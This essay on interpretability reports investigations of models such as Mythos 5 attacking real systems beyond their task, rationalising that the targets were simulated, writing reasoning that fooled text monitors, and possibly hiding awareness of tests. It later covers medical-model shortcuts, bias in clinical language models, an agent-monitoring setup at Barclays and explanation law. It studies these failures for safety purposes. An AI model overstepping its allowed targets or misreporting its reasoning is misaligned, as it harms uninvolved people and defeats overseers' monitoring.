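
Transcripts showed what the models had done, to whom and in what order, but were a poor guide to why. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as their written reasoning repeatedly said. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

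Mythos 5 might have made an honest mistake about whether the targets were real. It might have been able to recognise the real internet but reasoned its way to whatever conclusion let it carry on. Or that question might have had little influence on its actions, whatever it wrote.

To test the first explanation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap arises because the copies were asked directly and the original model was not. After 27% of its actions, the original gave no indication of whether the evidence was real. But after the other 72%, it labelled the evidence as part of the simulation.

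Järviniemi and colleagues found the same one-sidedness with a different method. They asked models whether the maintainer was a real person and identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. A common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had merely reasoned badly, some of their mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

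The model's written reasoning misled software as well as people. One of Anthropic's text monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the full Mythos 5 transcript, but about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also relied mainly on transcripts in their outside review of the Hugging Face break-in. Transcripts are a natural choice for investigators who must quickly establish what several agents did, but the Mythos 5 case suggests caution in using them to infer the agents' motives.

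Investigators can also question a model by cutting off a transcript at some point and inserting a message. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, up to 88% of its answers included an admission that its actions might affect the real world. By the time it published the package, almost none did. Admissions of possible harm appeared in 27% of answers when the model was told that its operators would not see the reply, and in 13% otherwise.

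These answers are hard to interpret. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time. If the model has a stable view, at least one of its two answers in those cases misreports it.

### What changed when investigators replayed the episodes

Replays don't depend on what the model reports about itself. Anthropic replayed the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the attack stayed at about 45%. If the model had let itself attack mainly because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

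Mythos 5 did change its behavior when Anthropic inserted a plain statement that the system was on the public internet. It never continued with its original approach, although in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Reminders about which systems the task covered had an effect that faded quickly:

| Where the reminder stood | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
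| Immediately before its next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. It found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It wrote openly that the website it attacked was real. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the share of replays in which the model acted against the site, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model read without changing anything. A note from the operator reduced the share to zero. The model's behavior depended on whether it had permission. A developer who assumed that both models were confused about simulations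 in the same way would have worked on the wrong fault in Opus 4.7.

Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, then replayed the episode from the point where the target disappeared. The model gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had repeatedly tried to abort its task, but the command did not work.

In one transcript, the internal model stopped when it saw a real company's name, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. With a fictitious company name, it never stopped. A single transcript can therefore make a model look more careful than it usually is.

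AISI instead changed the summary the model was working from. During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary, because the full record no longer fits in its context window. Mythos 5's summary had described real people with words such as "persona", which carried the error into everything that followed. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They simulated all the tools, so nothing the model did reached the internet.

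After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays, counting preparations as well as completed actions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues stress those three cases, and an explicit prohibition failing 12% of the time is alarming. But the prohibition also stopped 22 runs that the facts alone had not. Together with Anthropic's reminders, this suggests that Mythos 5 responded much more to instructions about what it was allowed to do than to evidence about whom it would harm.

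Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in three models.

Replays have weaknesses too. They usually begin after the model has already misbehaved, so it may just be continuing a pattern in its own record. The model may also detect that the tools are simulated. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs of a broader AISI test, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay analysis because it so often suspected a simulation.

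### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic also looked inside the models, mainly with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which put the content of an activation into words. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation *z*. The activation reconstructor reads only that explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average error:

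*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², where *z* is a text that the verbaliser wrote for *h*

The reconstructor learns to predict *h* from the explanation by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It tries several explanations for the same activation and becomes more likely to produce those that led to a smaller reconstruction error. If "a children's rhyme about a rabbit" allows a closer reconstruction than "a poem", training makes the fuller version more likely.

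Nothing in the formula requires an explanation to be readable or true. The two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from its starting point. They measured the quality of the reconstruction as

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

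where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The first stage gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in the activations therefore remains outside the reconstruction.

The most serious risk is that an NLA will invent details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a particular king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. One plausible reason is that the wrong king from the right dynasty may lead to almost the same activation, so training barely penalises the verbaliser for the mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme of an explanation is usually right even where its details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for several neighbouring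 tokens. Investigators can easily check claims about the input against the text, but they want claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, which nobody can check in the same way.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the prompt mentioned vodka, which might have led the model to answer in Russian. But the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

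The NLA explanations suggested that the model had fixed on Russian as the user's real first language, and they mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations referred to that language well before the model wrote in it. This led the team to search the training data, where they found faulty examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

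The sequence was close to ideal. A replay ruled out an obvious explanation, an internal reading suggested a better one, and the training data contained examples that would produce the behavior. Nobody had to trace how the model guesses a user's first language. A search for English prompts with foreign-language replies would have found the same faulty examples without any NLA, but somebody would have had to think of that search, which is much easier after reading an explanation about a user who was "really" Russian.

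NLAs also indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't write this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no independent record of the model's suspicions, so they checked whether the NLA explanations varied as expected across settings. Signs of suspicion were more common on tests than in real conversations, and became rarer when the researchers rewrote tests to be more realistic. This supports using NLAs to compare groups of transcripts, but gives much less assurance that any single explanation is correct.

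Researchers can also use an NLA's explanations to steer the model. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and passed both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two activations as a steering direction. At high enough strength, steering made the model end its rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The explanation had therefore captured something that affects the output, though imperfectly.

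In a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned by training it to seek the approval of flawed grading systems. Agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than agents with the comparison tools. They could succeed without seeing the training data that had caused the problem, which earlier methods had needed. This is good evidence that NLAs help find causes, but the task was simpler than a real incident because the model had one planted fault and someone knew the right answer.

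### What the activations added to the incident investigations

For the September assessment, Anthropic applied NLAs to the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded the package. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA explanation indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not.

A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in ordinary text. It detected hedges such as "probably" and "perhaps", which the model had not written, at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

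Both results are consistent with unspoken doubt, but they don't show that the model believed it was on the real internet and wrote the opposite. "A real payment page has loaded" could equally describe a page that looks realistic or a belief that the page is on the real internet, and NLAs produce made-up details.

Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to questions. For 103 of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, the NLA gave stable explanations that suggested rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could be innocent, because the model may have been writing an argument for continuing and the NLA may have just described that text.

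The internal research model had 10 such cases among 210 answers in which it stated that it would not attack a real target and then carried on. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't rule out the innocent reading, because answers in which the model stopped contain no argument for continuing.

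Anthropic describes the internal evidence as weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own. It trusts the written reasoning and the model's answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Given what happened to the July account, this assessment is a modest endorsement of reading activations.

Anthropic describes reading activations and editing transcripts, but not altering activations. A direct test would find a direction in the activations that represents "this is real", strengthen it while the model decides what to do, and check whether the model attacks less, using unrelated directions as controls. The replays give some reason to expect little change, because better evidence that the situation was real changed what the model said but not what it did. But the added evidence may have changed only what the model wrote, not what it represented internally, and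 altering the activations could show whether that happened.

AISI's main analysis used replays, written reasoning and answers to questions, but not activations. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded, much as Anthropic did, that Mythos 5 reasons towards whatever lets it finish the task. So the internal evidence was not necessary for the central finding, even if it added a reason to doubt that the model's confidence was sincere.

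### Looking for the cause in training

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches convenient conclusions, because such models complete more tasks. They had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect.

Anthropic did have access, and its findings don't fit the simplest version of this idea, in which reinforcement learning directly rewards biased reasoning. Such reasoning should then become more common as training proceeds, but mild forms, such as deciding that the tests won't check a forbidden shortcut, fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% near the end. The more specific habit of excusing bad conduct on the grounds that the environment is simulated appeared in about 0.025% of episodes. Most of these were computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible.

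These figures come from a language model that classified written reasoning, so they miss any bias that left no trace in the text. Anthropic is also unsure how closely the mild forms relate to the incident, and it did not find a single root cause.

It did show that one kind of training can produce similar behaviour. Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. This is evidence that the training caused the variant's behaviour. It makes reward hacking a plausible cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, but doesn't show that it was responsible.

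In other experiments, adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not covered. A fix can work even when nobody has identified the original cause of the problem.

### Whether the newer models are fixed

In retests, the newer models misbehaved less often than Mythos 5, but their rates depended heavily on the design of the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI built 100 scenarios of its own, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%.

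The newer models may also have recognised the tests. In AISI's scenarios, the possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the more recent Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's news article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

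Reading more transcripts is unlikely to settle this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. An internal signal would help more here than it did in explaining the incidents. Investigators could suppress the model's test awareness, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the harmful actions return. They would need good controls, but they would not need to understand how the model recognises a test.

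### OpenAI's misaligned persona

OpenAI had traced a different kind of misbehaviour a year earlier. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The training data contained no such answers, so it was unclear why narrow training had such a broad effect.

In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's activations before and after this kind of fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that had become more active, then steered with those features to see which affected the behaviour. Several seemed to represent misaligned characters. The team called the most influential one a toxic persona. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

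Strengthening this feature in the original model made it give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made those answers less common. Its activity also distinguished models that had become broadly misaligned from those that had not. The likely explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad code strengthened that imitation instead of teaching only a bad programming habit.

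The researchers fine-tuned the model again on a small number of good examples to reverse the change. For the model trained on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the measured misalignment to zero. A few hundred harmless examples generally restored good behaviour, even when they came from a different subject.

People could have tried that repair without knowing about the persona feature, since giving a badly trained model better examples is an obvious step. The feature provided an explanation of why a narrow fault spread and why a narrow correction could undo it. The team also proposed monitoring the feature during training as an early warning. Steering showed that the feature causes changes in the model's behavior, but no one traced how insecure code strengthens it or how later layers turn it into a malicious answer.

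### When a traced computation would be worth the trouble

Faulty translations in the training data caused the Russian replies, and insecure code in the training data caused the toxic persona. In each case, an internal signal linked the cause to the behaviour. For the internal research model and Opus 4.7, replays alone were enough to identify practical precautions, such as giving a model a working way to abandon a task and stating which systems are off limits. Those precautions change the model's circumstances but not its dispositions, which is a good reason to keep looking for the cause in training.

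Knowing the mechanism might help most in the Mythos 5 case, because neither the training records nor the activation readings showed a clear cause. For example, nobody knows why a reminder about the scope of the task lost more than half its effect within three turns. The attention layers may no longer carry the reminder to the point where the model chooses its next action, or they may still carry it but the model's own recent plans outweigh it. Repeating the reminder might be enough to fix the first problem, but to fix the second, the developer would have to change how the model weighs instructions against its plans.

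A probe could check whether the reminder is still decodable when the model acts, but not whether that information affects the decision. Goel and colleagues traced a comparable interaction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a statement of harmful intent drew attention away from the correct answer. Their prompts were short two-option questions, whereas the Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions, so researchers would first have to find a much shorter exchange in which the same reminder stops influencing the model.

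## Explaining high-stakes decisions in medicine and finance

The investigators who studied Mythos 5 wanted explanations that would help developers fix it. When a hospital or bank uses a model, other people also want explanations, for different purposes. Orgad and colleagues observe that a clinician needs reasons based on features of the case to justify a diagnosis, while a policymaker relies on summaries of how fair or compliant the whole system is.

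| Person | What they have to decide | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether to follow the model's advice for this patient | How reliable the model is for similar patients, and which findings drove the advice |
| Bank's risk manager | Whether to allow a model into use, and within what limits | Which inputs it relies on, where it fails, and a warning before a costly action |
| Regulator | Whether the system is safe and lawful for everyone it affects | Error rates for different groups, the origin of the data, and records of testing |
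| Patient or borrower | Whether to accept, correct or contest a decision | Which facts about them counted, and what would have changed the result |

None of these people obviously needs a traced computation. Two well-known failures show what kind of knowledge was missing when medical models went wrong.

### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

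*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that trained a model made of readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from patients who needed it.

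The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they didn't know what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have recommended sending them home too.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, with 46 facts about each. It adds up separate contributions:

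score = β₀ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

probability of death = σ(score)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one fact, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts. The function σ turns the total score into a probability, as it does for a linear probe. The model has only 56 of these terms, so a doctor can look at a graph of every one. A patient whose *f* terms sum to zero has a score of about −2.2, or a 10% risk of dying. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, which raises that patient's risk to about 23%.

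The new model also treated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The earlier project had missed the last two, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with those histories also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a talk by Caruana, the neural networks had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody noticed because the rule-based model had no rule about it. Doctors can repair the readable model by deleting a term or redrawing its graph.

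Tracing the computation inside the neural networks would have shown, at most, that asthma lowered the predicted risk. It could not have shown why, because the 46 facts did not include the intensive care that patients later received. People who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply that explanation. The readable model helped by showing which inputs it relied on, in a form that doctors could compare with what they knew.

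Doctors could have learned much of this from an opaque network by changing one fact at a time and recording how the prediction changed. They could also have tested every pair of facts, since 46 facts make only 1,035 pairs, and they would not have had to think of asthma in advance. This would have been less exact than reading the sum, because a network can combine many facts at once.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how people use the model. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model correct for actuarial uses such as health insurance, but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die given the care patients normally receive, while a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

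### Chest X-rays and the marks around the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned. The 408 positive images came from a collection assembled from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources also separated positive from negative images.

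The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the hospitals defined a case did not explain it.

Testing at other hospitals had revealed a problem but not its cause. DeGrave and colleagues next used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows that someone had added, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks altered the lungs as a radiologist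 would expect, but they often added or removed the side markers too.

To confirm that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, probably because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

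The missing knowledge was again about which inputs the networks relied on and how the data had been produced. The decisive experiments all altered the images rather than the activations, and nobody needed to know how a network recognises a letter.

The study also shows why testing at another hospital is not enough. In images from either source, networks can recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray passed front to back or back to front. If such a feature correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease.

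Researchers can also check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one specified shortcut. In COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, these networks could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast alone. They detected no such difference in three collections curated by medical professionals. But a clean result applies only to the shortcuts someone thought to test for. One of the three collections, BIMCV, was also the source of the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset, and networks trained on that dataset did badly on data from elsewhere.

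These models may never have harmed a patient. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that at least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors normally diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Readable models, clinical trials and misleading heat maps

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. In one example,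 a few short rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in US courts.

Caruana and colleagues' results support Rudin on accuracy, at least for data in tables. On the pneumonia data, their readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a much less readable method. They also predicted which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using nearly 4,000 facts about each. On that task, the readable model had an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.784 for the best opaque model.

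The readmission model has thousands of terms, so nobody can easily check all of it, but a doctor can still see exactly what counted for one patient. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the largest contributions came from 40 past hospital visits and 19 inpatient stays in the previous year. These reasons are faithful because they are the numbers the model added up. They are still correlations, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading such a model as a list of causes. They also warn that adding or removing a related input can change a term's graph.

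Rudin's advice is harder to follow for X-rays and written notes, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new image with parts of known examples, so that a user can see which comparisons affected the classification. But the network compares activations, and two patches may have similar activations for reasons that a person wouldn't recognise. No one has built a general-purpose language model that doctors could read like a graph of risk against age, so a hospital that wants a general-purpose language model has to use an opaque one.

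The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that using an opaque model can be reasonable. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Medicine accepts such treatments because trials show that they help. Theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London therefore opposes choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one, and wants each system carefully tested for its intended use.

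London's argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks doctors must understand a model before using it. It also fits the pneumonia case, where the mistake would have been to use a prediction made under normal care to decide who gets that care. But the 1990s team was preparing the kind of trial that the argument relies on. If the networks had decided who went home, the trial might have revealed the asthma problem only through patients' deaths. Instead, someone found the problem by reading the rule, before any patient was at risk.

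A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas a model's inputs can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or alters its admission policy. Under London's argument, hospitals could still use opaque models, but they would have to keep testing them. The argument doesn't justify using the COVID-19 networks, because their impressive results came from stored images rather than trials.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) criticizes the explanations that doctors receive for opaque models. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to an abnormal shadow there, the outline of the heart or the image's texture. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation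 as a better basis for trust than explanations of single cases.

In the X-ray study, some of DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the lungs, and a doctor who saw only one of those would have been wrongly reassured, because the network owed most of its performance to shortcuts. Yet the same kind of map helped the researchers discover the shortcuts, because they looked at many images and then tested their suspicions by experiment. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that developers and auditors can use explanations this way to study a model's overall behaviour. DeGrave and colleagues go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in clinics.

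Good average performance in validation is a reason to adopt a model, but it offers little help when a doctor disagrees with the model about a particular patient. A faithful explanation would help, for example by letting the doctor see that the model lowered its risk estimate because the patient has asthma, and overrule it. Ghassemi and colleagues object that current methods can't provide faithful explanations for opaque models, and an unfaithful one may persuade the doctor to accept a mistake.

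### Looking for race and gender inside clinical language models

Language models that read patients' notes are a natural place to try newer methods, since their inputs can't be listed in a table. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct to describe imaginary patients with various diseases. Women made up 98% of the patients it described with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, compared with about 64% in US studies.

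Using activation patching, researchers found that the model's information about gender was concentrated in the middle layers. They copied an activation from the sentence "The patient is Male", at double strength, into one layer at the name of the disease. The model then described every imaginary patient as male, and the rest of the description changed little. Information about race was spread over more layers and was harder to change.

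They then gave the model 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. When they patched in a gender or a race, the model judged women to be at risk 3.5 percentage points more often than men, and Black patients 8.3 points more often than white patients. Stating the patient's gender or race in the prompt instead gave gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points.

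The prompt had therefore revealed both biases without access to the model's internals. Ahsan and colleagues argue that patching may reveal biases that don't appear in a model's output when the prompt mentions race. The larger racial gap under patching might be an example, but the researchers had also doubled the activation's strength, which could have exaggerated the gap.

A follow-up study makes a better case for examining a model's internals. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched two Gemma 2 models for SAE features that predicted a patient's race from hospital notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. The most predictive feature was active on "African American", as expected, but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

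Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened this feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients had little effect. The models had to name the patient's race before answering, but none of the reasons they gave for their judgements mentioned it. A doctor who relied on those reasons would not have known that race had affected the answer.

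Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly because it produced many positive answers, so the 51 and 80 points do not measure how much race normally affects these models' answers.

Removing the feature was less successful as a remedy. When the smaller model invented patients who abused cocaine, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced that share to 64%, and deleting the feature reduced it to 46%. But on more realistic tasks, such as assessing risks from a patient's notes, deleting several race-related features barely changed the answers. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of five tests but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more entangled with medical concepts in complicated cases.

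A signal was enough to expose a troubling association but not to remove it from the tasks that matter. Knowing how the models combine race with clinical facts might show what to remove. For now, a hospital would do better to try the instruction first and test it on pairs of notes that differ only in race.

### Barclays watches an agent's next step

The best-documented recent attempt in finance comes from the British bank Barclays. In May 2025, two of its analysts published *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), presenting what they believed to be the first application of mechanistic interpretability to language models in finance. They described such methods as not yet widely adopted. A year later they published a second paper under the same main title, about AI agents that use tools such as databases, calculators and email.

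The method that Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe takes these steps before each action:

1. Average the model's activations over the last 32 tokens, at several layers.
2. Pass each average through an SAE to get a list of active features.
3. Use one linear probe on those features to judge whether the task now requires a tool, and another to judge whether the next tool action carries low, medium or high risk.
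4. Compare the results with what the agent is about to do, and allow the action, block it or send it to a person for review.

Looking something up counts as low risk, for example, while logging in to a system or sending an external message counts as high risk. If the first probe indicates that a calculation is needed but the agent is about to answer without one, the monitor could pause the agent. Tatsat and Shater built and tested the probes on two open models, but the fourth step is a proposal for how a bank might use them.

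Tatsat and Shater kept the sparse autoencoder (SAE) even though an ordinary probe on the raw activations predicted better, because a risk manager who has to justify stopping an agent can then point to named features instead of an unexplained score. This helps only if the names are right. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. A bank would need to check the labels against its own documents.

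Tatsat and Shater also deleted the most important features and observed how the probes' outputs changed. They note that this shows what the monitor relies on, not what makes the agent choose an action. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, present the method as mechanistic interpretability, but it uses signals without tracing how the agent decides.

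The paper contrasts the monitor with logs, which record an action after it has happened. A bank could also have ordinary software inspect each tool request after the agent writes it and before the system carries it out. Tatsat and Shater assigned their risk levels using groups of keywords, so a simple filter should catch many of the same high-risk requests. Their probes could add more when an agent fails to use a tool it needs, because then there is no request to inspect.

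*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, October 2026) describes the system as a "research setup", so it is not yet evidence that a bank depends on such a monitor. The controls Barclays already uses are broader. *Barclays built a risk framework for GenAI from scratch* reports that the bank introduced firm-wide rules for generative AI in early 2026. Eleven teams help to assess proposed uses, and the framework includes 35 controls.

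### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or sort emergency patients by urgency. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on the list, so Article 86 does not cover it.

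The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for the systems on that list to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it depends on the postponed provisions that define which systems are high-risk. Lawyers can therefore dispute how far anyone can use the right before December 2027.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, people can ask for human review and contest the result. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

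In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what a company must tell someone about an automated decision, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company must describe clearly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A lender can find that out by changing the inputs and running the model again.

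In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. But under the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may just state "length of residence".

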